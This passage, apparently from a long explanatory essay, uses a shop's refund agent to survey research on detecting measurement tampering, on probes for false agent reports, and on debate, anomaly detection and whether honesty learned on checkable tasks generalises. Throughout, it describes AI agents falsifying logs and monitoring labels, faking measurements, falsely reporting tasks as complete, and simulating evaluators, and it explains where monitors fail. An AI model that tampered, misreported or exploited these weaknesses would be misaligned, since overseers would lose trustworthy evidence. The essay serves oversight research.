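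Agents can also falsify the evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* includes a case study of models falsifying labels used to monitor AI systems. If the refund agent wrote the false line in the returns log, the shop needs evidence that the agent couldn't alter, or that it would have had to alter separately.

Such evidence can come from the consequences of the event. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) represents a false reading as a change to the recorded value alone, which leaves the real state and its consequences unchanged. A change in the real state can affect what comes after it. If the kettle really came back, there should be one more kettle on the returns shelf and perhaps a claim for credit from the manufacturer, neither of which a false log entry would produce.

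The shop has to check for consequences of the kettle's return, not of the log entry. In that paper's model, readings have no effects of their own, but a shop's log entries do. The agent pays the refund because of the entry, so it would pay even if the kettle had not come back.

### When extra measurements help

Suppose a program, an LLM judge and a manager each check the shop's refunds, and each misses 10 percent of failures. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss a given failure is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. But if they all rely on the same log, a false entry gives all three the same wrong information. They can then all miss the same 10 percent of failures, in which case the three checks together catch no more than one would alone.

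Most sets of checks fall somewhere between these cases. Let *c* be the share of failures in which one shared cause, such as a false log entry, defeats every check. In the remaining failures, each check misses independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *k* checks miss a failure is

Pr(all miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*qᵏ*.

Adding checks reduces only the last term. The table shows what happens when each check still misses 10 percent of failures overall.

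| Failures with a shared cause | Failures that three checks all miss | Failures that ten checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | Almost none |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

If 1 percent of failures have a shared cause, three checks are about ten times worse than the shop would expect if it assumed they were independent. Adding seven more checks would then barely help, but replacing one of the three with a look at the shelf could help a lot.

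The shop can estimate how often two checks miss the same failures by staging some. If staff create 1,000 faulty refunds and each check misses 100, independent checks should miss about 10 of the same refunds. If they miss 60 of the same refunds, something is causing both checks to fail together.

This test may not predict what happens when an agent is trying to hide a failure. Dust on a camera lens and a typing error in a log are unrelated, so accidents will rarely make both the camera and the log wrong, but an agent can tamper with both so that they show a kettle. The shop therefore also has to ask what each measurement depends on and who can change it. For example, a warehouse worker's shelf count is a useful check on the log only if she doesn't copy her figure from the log.

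Disagreement between measurements is also evidence of tampering. If an agent replaces the footage from one of two cameras but not the other, the two recordings conflict. When an honest plan goes wrong, both cameras are more likely to show the bad result.

### Telling real success from tampering

Measurement tampering means causing measurements to show a good result without producing that result. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides tests for detecting it. Each test case contains a text describing a situation and some actions, several yes-or-no measurements, and the true outcome.

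The cases are either trusted or untrusted. People understand the trusted cases well enough to rule out tampering, so all the measurements match the truth. For example, a developer might collect such cases while an AI system is still imitating human demonstrations, before reinforcement learning teaches it methods that people can't follow. The untrusted cases are more complicated, and the detector's designer has their measurements but not their true outcomes.

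The hard cases are those where every measurement is positive. Such a case is a real positive if the good outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. A detector's score is its AUROC at telling the two apart. A detector that used only the measurements would score 0.5, because they are all positive in both kinds of case.

Roger and colleagues created four sets of such cases.

| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
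|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three lines of Python that test a simulated vault for a diamond's shine, hardness and name | The robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine and the name |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on a bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | An AI system misses its profit target and builds a fake bank website and fake records |
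| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and references to a movie | The instruction that should have added these features didn't apply, but other instructions added similar ones |
| Function correctness | Results of tests on a short program | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first one, and every test adds a number to itself |

They first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. They hoped that making these predictions would require the model to determine whether the diamond was still there. If so, its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, should contain that information. They then tried to extract the information with a probe, a small classifier that takes this internal activity as its input.

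Their most successful method used failed tampering to detect successful tampering. They trained a probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases with conflicting measurements, where some tampering had probably failed. They then applied it to cases where all the measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering would leave similar traces inside the model. They trained another probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, assuming that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. In a third method, they removed from the model's internal activity the information about whether all measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what was left in the trusted cases.

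On the diamond cases, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one passage that none of the methods came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in another that all four did. On the stories, the probes did better than the baselines but were far from perfect. Two methods helped with the text properties, and none beat the baselines on function correctness.

The failure on function correctness has several possible explanations. The model was much worse at predicting individual measurements there, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the diamonds. Conflicting test results are also poor evidence of tampering in programming, because an honest but faulty program often passes some tests and fails others.

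Roger and colleagues got these results in 2023, with small models and tampering they had mostly scripted themselves. They did not test an agent that was trying to evade the detector. An agent whose tampering never failed would also leave no conflicting measurements for the probe to learn from. The researchers suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a model to tamper in an environment where it can do little harm.

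Even a perfect tampering detector would cover only some results. Roger and colleagues expect that developers would have to judge most actions within about a week, so the method can use only short-term consequences. These must also be concrete, clear to people and affordable to measure. In their example of an AI system that runs a power plant, a developer could find out whether the plant was really generating electricity or the system had hacked the meters. The return of the kettle also qualifies. The customer's renewal comes too late, and even untampered instruments could not settle whether the agent treated her fairly.

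### Looking for the wrong reason

Researchers have since tested a more general idea, mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the SmartVault report, aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras. In trusted cases, several cameras show a diamond because there is one. If the cameras agree for some other reason, such as a thief faking the footage, the predictor should produce the same picture through a different internal process. Researchers could build a detector for that difference without knowing what kind of tampering to expect.

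In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors that use a model's internal features. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but need improvement before being used where mistakes are serious.

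*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC scores of at least 0.98 for detecting backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. The method measures how well trusted examples can account for the model's response to a new input, and it worked even when attackers had disguised the model's internal activity.

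This result is much better, but it is for a different problem, detecting backdoors. Roger and colleagues point out that most tests of backdoor detection use backdoors planted on purpose, while an agent may learn to tamper with measurements without anyone intending it. We therefore can't tell from a high score on backdoors how well the method would detect a falsified returns log.

### Internal signs of a false report

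Other researchers use an agent's internal activity to check whether its report will match its transcript. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 3,210 runs from three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. In 940 of those runs, the final report falsely claimed or implied that the task was complete.

The researchers knew which reports were false because they had set up the failures. In some tasks, a file was missing or the agent couldn't download it, so the agent could not do what the user had asked. People then read the final report to see whether the agent had admitted this. In other tasks, all the tools worked.

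The MCAIR probe combines the model's internal activity at the first step, over the last few steps before the report, and at the report itself. It had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the model. The best LLM judge for each model scored between 0.82 and 0.85, although the judges could read the files and, in some tests, the whole transcript. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

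Part of the probe's score may come from recognizing tasks that had gone wrong. Every false report came from a task the agent couldn't complete, while many of the truthful ones came from tasks where everything worked. A probe that detected only that something had gone wrong would do fairly well on these reports, but it couldn't tell an agent about to admit a failure from one about to hide it.

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving the agent an obstacle in every task. They trained their detectors on 1,500 runs of Qwen3-14B and tested them on 500. In half of each set, the agent reported the obstacle honestly, and in the other half it guessed, invented a file or otherwise misled the user.

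For each run, Li and colleagues identified the first step at which the agent's behavior showed which course it would take. Their detectors used only internal activity from before that step. A detector using all the earlier steps had an AUROC of 0.89, and one trained without the last seven of those steps had an AUROC of 0.90.

The same detectors did about as well as guessing when they had only the first step of a run, with an average AUROC of 0.51. The average rose to 0.80 when they had the first ten steps. This pattern fits better with an agent that drifts toward a false report as its attempts fail than with one that planned to deceive from the beginning. It could also mean that the detectors couldn't recognize an early plan, because Li and colleagues had trained them on later steps.

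To test whether the signal affected behavior, the researchers shifted the model's internal activity toward the average for honest runs whenever a detector flagged a run. Of the 216 flagged runs that would otherwise have ended in deception, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. The overall deception rate fell from 50 to 27 percent, which is a large improvement but still leaves a customer with a substantial chance of a false report.

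Xu and colleagues tried a gentler correction, telling the agent to review its evidence and revise its report when the MCAIR probe gave a high risk score. Across two models and three sets of instructions, the average rate of false reports fell from about 57 to 16 percent. Some of this improvement may have come from asking the agent to check its work. A shop could ask for that check after every refund without reading the model's internal activity, which it usually can't read if it rents the model from a developer.

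Reading a model's internal activity may also reveal less beyond the transcript than these scores suggest. An agent that is about to invent a file may already have written something a careful reader would notice. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The task was different from detecting false reports, but the result is a good reason to compare every new probe with a strong reader of the same transcript.

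### A detector needs known answers

All these detectors are trained and scored on cases where someone knows the truth. The shop has no such cases for a hidden result.

Suppose 1,000 log entries record a kettle as delivered, but 50 of them are false. A perfect detector would flag those 50. If the shop grades the detector against the log, it will count all 50 flags as false alarms and put the detector's accuracy at 95 percent. A detector that never flags anything would score 100 percent. Training a detector on labels taken from the log would therefore teach it to agree with the log.

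Staging failures gives the shop correct labels, because staff know which entries are false. They could remove some kettles from the shelf, leave their entries in the log, and see whether the detector flags them. But a detector may learn to recognize the staging. For example, staff might always falsify entries at the end of the day, while an agent falsifies them whenever a customer becomes impatient. The shop can guard against this by also inspecting some ordinary returns at random, which gives reliable labels for the mistakes and falsifications that really occur.

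MCAIR offers some evidence that a probe can work outside the conditions it was trained on. When Xu and colleagues trained the probe on two kinds of instructions and tested it on a third, its AUROC stayed between about 0.90 and 0.93. But it is a fairly small change to tell the agent to be honest instead of telling it not to give up. For new kinds of task, the researchers gave the probe some labeled examples to adapt to.

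That remedy isn't available when people can't determine the truth even by inspecting the result. Christiano and colleagues point out that in the hardest SmartVault cases, the human evaluators would often give the wrong answer, so nobody could produce reliable training data. A developer could measure a detector's accuracy on simple thefts and hope that it held for sophisticated ones, but couldn't check this directly.

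Correct labels can also be misread. Li and colleagues labeled runs by what the agent did, and they caution that their detectors predict behavior and are not direct evidence of an intention to deceive. The distinction hardly matters to the shop, because an unreported failure does the same harm whether or not the agent meant to deceive. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a model is confused or dishonest, since the two need different corrections.

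### Where the Alignment Research Center's work stands

In 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year, either toward a solution or toward understanding why the problem was hard. It has since changed its approach. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of its researchers, ARC has mostly put mechanistic anomaly detection on hold, and nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

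ARC now works mainly on predicting a model's behavior from its weights, the numbers set in training, instead of from a sample of its answers. Testers who rely on samples assume the model will behave the same way on other inputs. That assumption is risky when a model recognizes tests or when failures are very rare.

The post illustrates the difference with a problem about whole numbers. Suppose we want to know how many numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Let *λ*(*i*) be 1 if the number *i* has an even number and −1 if it has an odd number. If we check *m* numbers, the two methods estimate the average of *λ* as follows:

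sampling estimate = (1/*m*) Σ *λ*(*i*)

mechanistic estimate = (1/2³⁰) Σ *λ*(*i*)

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 530 have an even number of prime factors. If we score each of these as +1 and the rest as -1, the sum is 60. The sampling estimate is therefore 0.06, which implies that 53 percent of all the numbers have an even number of prime factors. The mechanistic estimate is practically 0, which implies about 50 percent. It assumes at the start that even and odd are equally common, and each number we check corrects the estimate only for that number.

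The starting assumption may be wrong. ARC thinks that when such an estimate fails badly, there is a reason, and that adding the reason to the calculation would correct the estimate. For an AI model, this would mean finding the structure that training has put into its weights. ARC hopes to track that structure as it forms, use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce the estimate.

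So far, ARC's main results are for much simpler systems. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows an approximate probability distribution through a basic neural network, layer by layer, without running the network on any input. For wide networks with random weights, the method predicts the average output much more accurately than random sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods on random networks.

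A trained model is harder because its weights aren't random. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. ARC has also spent little time on how to describe the inputs real users send or how to define the good behavior a model should aim for.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the SmartVault report, returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as resting on two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He estimates about a 10 percent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He considers the attempt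 worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

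## What can be checked when no measurement settles whether a plan worked?

Before anyone can estimate how often the refund agent will misbehave, someone has to decide what counts as misbehavior. Everyone at the shop agrees that falsifying the returns log counts. But the managers disagree about whether the agent treated the kettle customer fairly when it refunded her $40 but not her postage, and checking the warehouse shelf or the model's weights won't settle that.

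Strategy advice and conceptual research have the same problem. Experts have to judge whether the work was any good, and they may not agree.

### What the records can still settle

Some of the managers' disagreement may be about facts. The transcript shows how often the agent asked the customer to explain the crack, and the payment records show whether other customers with cracked goods got their postage back. If one manager thinks the agent was fair because the shop never refunds postage, she may change her mind when the records show that it refunded postage to 45 of the last 50 such customers. If she replies that those 45 refunds were mistakes, the managers disagree about values, and more records won't settle that.

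Checking the measurable parts of a plan can also show that it failed. Neither manager would call the treatment fair if the money had never arrived. If an agent advises the shop to sell more expensive kettles, the owners can check whether staff followed the advice, what the new stock cost, whether it sold and whether regular customers left. Heavy losses would count strongly against the advice, but good sales would not prove it right, because the owners could still disagree about whether they wanted to run that kind of shop.

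### Two research projects judged by experts

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combined records of this kind with expert judgment. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model differs from the data it learned from. The agent couldn't look up the answers because neither paper was public. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

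The agent was Claude Opus 4.8. For each project it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access.

| | Personas project | Detector project |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model budget spent | Just over a third | 40% |
| Exploration before settling on an approach | 5 hours of a planned 42 | Settled 40 hours early |
| Kept to the nine-page limit | No | No |
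| References in the agent's paper and in the original | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |
| Original authors' overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

A program could have filled in every row except the last. The logs also show that the agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers. The one harmful side effect they found was that an agent had saved an access token in its code repository, where other people might find it.

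The original authors could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions. In the detector project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this "a huge leap". A program that reran the experiments would have got the same numbers and missed the problem. The authors could also tell that the agents had understood the questions, because the agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. David Africa, who graded the personas project, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

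Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. By the method used earlier for clean test records, an agent that succeeded on as many as 78 percent of such projects would have a 5 percent chance of failing both (0.22²). Before the experiment, the study's coauthors had given a median 30 percent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, both would fail about half the time (0.7²), so the result is little evidence against their forecast.

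The reasons for the rejections are more informative than the number of them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. The model made many of the same mistakes, although it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. But the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

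### Splitting a judgment into parts

Reviews this thorough take experts days, which is why the study covered only two papers. A shop with thousands of refunds a month needs a faster method, and could replace the hard question with several easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a training method based on this idea, iterated amplification, which combines answers to the easier questions into a training signal for the hard question.

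To judge whether the agent treated the customer fairly, the shop might ask whether the agent followed the refund policy, answered her questions, was polite, and gave her what it gave other customers in her position. Managers who disagree about whether the agent was fair may find that they agree on three of these answers and disagree only on the fourth.

This assumes that a case has been handled well if every part of it passes. Suppose the agent asks the customer for one more detail every day for eight days. Each message is polite and within the policy, so each passes, but the customer has spent more than a week trying to get $40 back. The shop could add a question about the total delay, but only after someone had looked at the whole case and noticed the problem.

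A list of parts can also fail to show how much each part matters. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The experts considered the hand-picked data one of the most damaging faults, but the AI reviews mentioned it among many minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight and added caveats instead of collecting better data.

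The more parts a conclusion depends on, the more likely a reviewer also is to misjudge at least one. If she judges each of ten parts correctly 95 percent of the time, and her errors are independent, she will judge all ten correctly only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

### Checking whether the answers are consistent

A checker who doesn't know the right answers can still find out whether an agent's answers contradict each other. Suppose the agent gives a 70 percent probability that an independent panel would call its refund decision fair (*A*) and a 60 percent probability that the panel would call its messages fair (*B*). The probability that the panel would approve of both has a minimum:

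Pr(*A* and *B*) ≥ Pr(*A*) + Pr(*B*) − 1 = 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3.

The panel rejects the decision 30 percent of the time and the messages 40 percent of the time. Even if these cases never overlap, they add up to only 70 percent, so the panel must approve both at least 30 percent of the time. If the agent puts the chance of approving both at 20 percent, at least one of its three numbers must be wrong.

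An agent that bet on those numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if *A* is true and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if *B* is true. It would also sell, for 20 cents, a ticket worth $1 if both are true. After all three trades, it would lose at least 10 cents whatever the panel decided.

The check doesn't show which number is wrong, and numbers that pass it may still all be wrong. If the agent gives 42 percent for both, its numbers are consistent, but the panel might still reject nearly everything it does.

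The shop can run a similar check without probabilities. It could show the agent two identical complaints under different names and ask whether it would be fair to refuse postage in each case. If the answers differ and the names don't justify the difference, at least one answer is wrong. If the answers match, the agent could still be treating both customers unfairly.

### Reviewing the reasoning

A reviewer can look for a faulty step in an agent's reasoning. This works only if the fault is in one of the steps and the reviewer can recognize it. The conclusion that Nguyen criticized was such a fault. The agent's own AI reviewer also found it, noting that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work.

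Other faults occur even when every step is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions that avoid the reasoning a science problem is meant to test. For example, a model might find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that could contain it, when the problem was designed to test mathematical analysis. The paper used a program that checks individual steps to find such shortcuts, but only about 42 percent of the solutions the program flagged contained one.

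Asking AI judges directly whether a solution had avoided the intended reasoning gave better results, but the judges applied different standards. On the same 300 solutions, judges from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26 percent, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46 percent. The judges also tended to miss shortcuts in problems they couldn't solve themselves.

Reading an explanation can make a judge less accurate. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that can judge images as well as text. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' rejection rate by about 13 percentage points on average. When shown an explanation, judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of the answers they had labeled "definitely incorrect" without one. An explanation with no real content changed only about 10 percent of these verdicts. Explanations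 written to persuade were no more misleading than ordinary ones, so an agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer even when the agent isn't trying to deceive.

A shop can limit this effect by having the reviewer record her own verdict from the transcript before she reads the agent's justification.

### Debate between models

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Each system could point out flaws in the other's argument that a reviewer would miss. Debate assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws, and that the judge will recognize a flaw once someone points it out.

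*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half the judges would start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose the right answer 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

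Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. After the debates, the judges were only moderately better than that. Combining several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance.

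Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) created 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also favor whatever changes verdicts.

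This happened when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticize solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs, the critic's arguments grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 150 words. The model then reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The critic also kept the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stable for much longer. Without a critic, that ability steadily declined because the model was learning to fool the judge.

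A single critique may work nearly as well as a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with letting a model defend its own answer unopposed. Debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

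All four studies used questions with known answers so that they could measure accuracy. Elasky and colleagues call it an untested hypothesis that their result extends to areas where nobody can verify the answer. Debate could still help the shop's managers by bringing out facts. For example, a critic might point out that the agent made the customer explain the crack three times. A manager could confirm this in the transcript but would still have to decide how much it matters.

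### Scoring reports by how well they agree

Another approach compares independent reports with each other. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, developed a way to do this without asking which report is better. Suppose several agents each summarize the shop's transcripts. A language model then looks at pairs of summaries and decides whether both describe the same transcript. The score is

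Pr(answers "same" | same transcript) + Pr(answers "different" | different transcripts) − 1.

A model scores 0 if it guesses, and 0.5 if it recognizes 80 percent of the matching pairs and 70 percent of the non-matching pairs.

An agent that leaves things out or makes things up will usually have less in common with an honest agent's summary. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this precise. Let *Yᵢ* and *Yⱼ* be what two agents observed, and let *θ*(*Yᵢ*) be an altered version of the first agent's report. Then

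*I*(*θ*(*Yᵢ*); *Yⱼ*) ≤ *I*(*Yᵢ*; *Yⱼ*),

where *I* measures how much information the two share. An agent therefore can't expect to gain by altering its report, provided that it uses only what it observed and doesn't coordinate with the other agent.

Robertson and Koyejo tested how well the method distinguished pairs of faithful reports from pairs in which one agent had distorted its report or made little effort. For translations and summaries, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77. When the researchers made superficial changes to one set of summaries, such as changing the case of some letters, the method's AUROC stayed above 0.70, while that of an AI judge that could see the original text fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. But the method scored only 0.54, barely better than guessing, on reviews of research papers, which depend more on expert judgment than the other nine kinds of text tested.

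They did not test an agent that adds shared but useless detail. Two refund agents could both list the order number and the exact time of every message. Their reports would match closely even if neither mentioned how often the customer had to explain the crack.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the reporters make the same mistakes, and AI judges often do. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was right 89.61 percent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one automated judge had been confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Researchers could count these shared errors because they had correct answers to compare with. Without such answers, if several models shared a mistaken view of fairness, researchers could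 not tell from their agreement that they were wrong.

### Is judging work easier than producing it?

All these methods assume that people or AI systems can judge work they would find hard to produce. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Leike wanted AI systems to do most of it while people concentrated on evaluating the results.

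Leike argues that evaluation is easier than production in many areas. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Leike adds that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else.

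John Wentworth disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks most things he has bought, from his carpet to his refrigerator, have flaws that he didn't notice and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expects alignment research done by AI systems to have similar unnoticed flaws, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

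Wentworth also argues that many real tasks have no test that a buyer could write down. Someone buying a refrigerator, for example, can't state the conditions that would make it the best one for him, so he couldn't check a proof that it was. Even a clear failure may not show who was at fault. If 100 workers each make one part of a product and the product fails, a worker may never learn whether his own part was good.

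Critics reply that a purchase can be worthwhile even if the product could be better, and that a reviewer can send back anything she doesn't understand. The shop could refuse any refund policy too complicated for a manager to follow. This would protect it from policies the manager knows she can't judge, but not from a fault in a policy that looks simple to her.

Leike accepts some exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else has forged it. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate, and he considers it an open question how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. The Ideation–Execution Gap study suggests that this feedback matters, since experts rated the AI agent's research ideas much lower once someone had carried them out.

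Both sides cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. Leike points out that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the experiments show peer review is unreliable, since about half the accepted papers would have been rejected by another committee. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Correcting the observed 77 percent for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.39. Reviewers therefore learn something real about a paper in a small fraction of the time it takes to write, but they also miss or disagree about a great deal.

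The two rejected papers are similarly ambiguous evidence. The AI reviewers could find faults that the agent couldn't fix, which supports Leike's view. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected anything. The human graders judged the work confidently, but they had spent months on the same questions. If good judgment depends on having done similar work, evaluation requires more work than the hours spent reading. Greenblatt observed that agents skip difficult parts whose absence is hard to notice, which is closer to what Wentworth would predict.

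Leike and Wentworth disagree partly because they use different standards. Leike's argument requires evaluation to be good enough that people can make progress by delegating, while Wentworth worries about the important faults that remain when the buyer is satisfied. Researchers can partly measure how well reviewers catch faults by planting some in good work and counting how many they find in a limited time. OpenAI used a version of this method, making some model answers better or worse to see whether people could tell. But researchers can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about, and Wentworth's argument is about faults that nobody thinks to look for.

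## Does honesty learned on checkable plans carry over to uncheckable ones?

Reviewers who can't find every fault in an agent's work could ask the agent to point them out. This helps only if the agent answers honestly when nobody can check the answer. Developers hope to teach that honesty by using questions they can check. For example, the shop could reward the refund agent for accurate reports about refund entries, tool errors and parcels that staff have opened, then rely on its reports about parcels that nobody opened.

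Greater ability alone doesn't seem to make models honest. *The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test on real scientific requests, two models had almost equal overall scores, but one overclaimed in 9.7 percent of assessments and the other in 32.6 percent.

### Two models that look alike in training

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model trained to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels snippets of code, and training rewards the model for matching the engineer's verdicts. Two kinds of model could earn a perfect score. An honest model gives its own best guess about the code. An evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluator would accept, even when its own best guess is different.

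Suppose training uses only easy snippets, which the engineer always judges correctly, and both models understand code better than she does.

| Snippet | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: adds two numbers with `a + b` | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Easy: adds two numbers with `a - b` | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Hard: a search that fails only on enormous lists | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |
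| Hard: a strange-looking shortcut that always works | Correct | Faulty | Correct | Faulty |

The models agree on every easy snippet, so the engineer can't find out which one she has by adding more easy snippets. After training, the simulator would approve the faulty search, and she would have no reason to doubt it because she would have approved the search herself.

The evaluator doesn't have to be a person. A refund agent that an LLM judge grades could learn to predict the judge.

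### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues study this problem in a simple mathematical setting. The world consists of facts, some of which cause others. The agent and the developers each observe some of these facts. Each question names a fact, and the agent answers with a value. The developers choose the training data, the reward and the learning method, but the reward can depend only on facts they observe. They succeed if they get a capable agent that answers honestly, even about facts hidden from them.

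In one example, an agent reads weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can reward it for stating the temperature correctly. They can't directly grade its answer about whether the sun was shining, because the reports don't mention sunshine. The agent may still be able to make a good guess, since sunshine affects the temperature.

An honest answer can be false because the agent lacks information, like the referee whose linesmen misled him, or because the agent misinterprets good information. Friedl and colleagues imagine another referee, whose linesmen are always right but who believes someone has bribed them. When he disallows a fair goal, his decision is honest but wrong.

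They prove that honest answers are always true when neither problem arises. The agent's observations must settle the answer, and the agent must be capable enough. Let *δ* be the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. An earlier theorem shows that as *δ* shrinks, the agent's model of the world approaches the real one. If the observations settle the answer, the true answer's real probability is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least

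1 − *cδ*,

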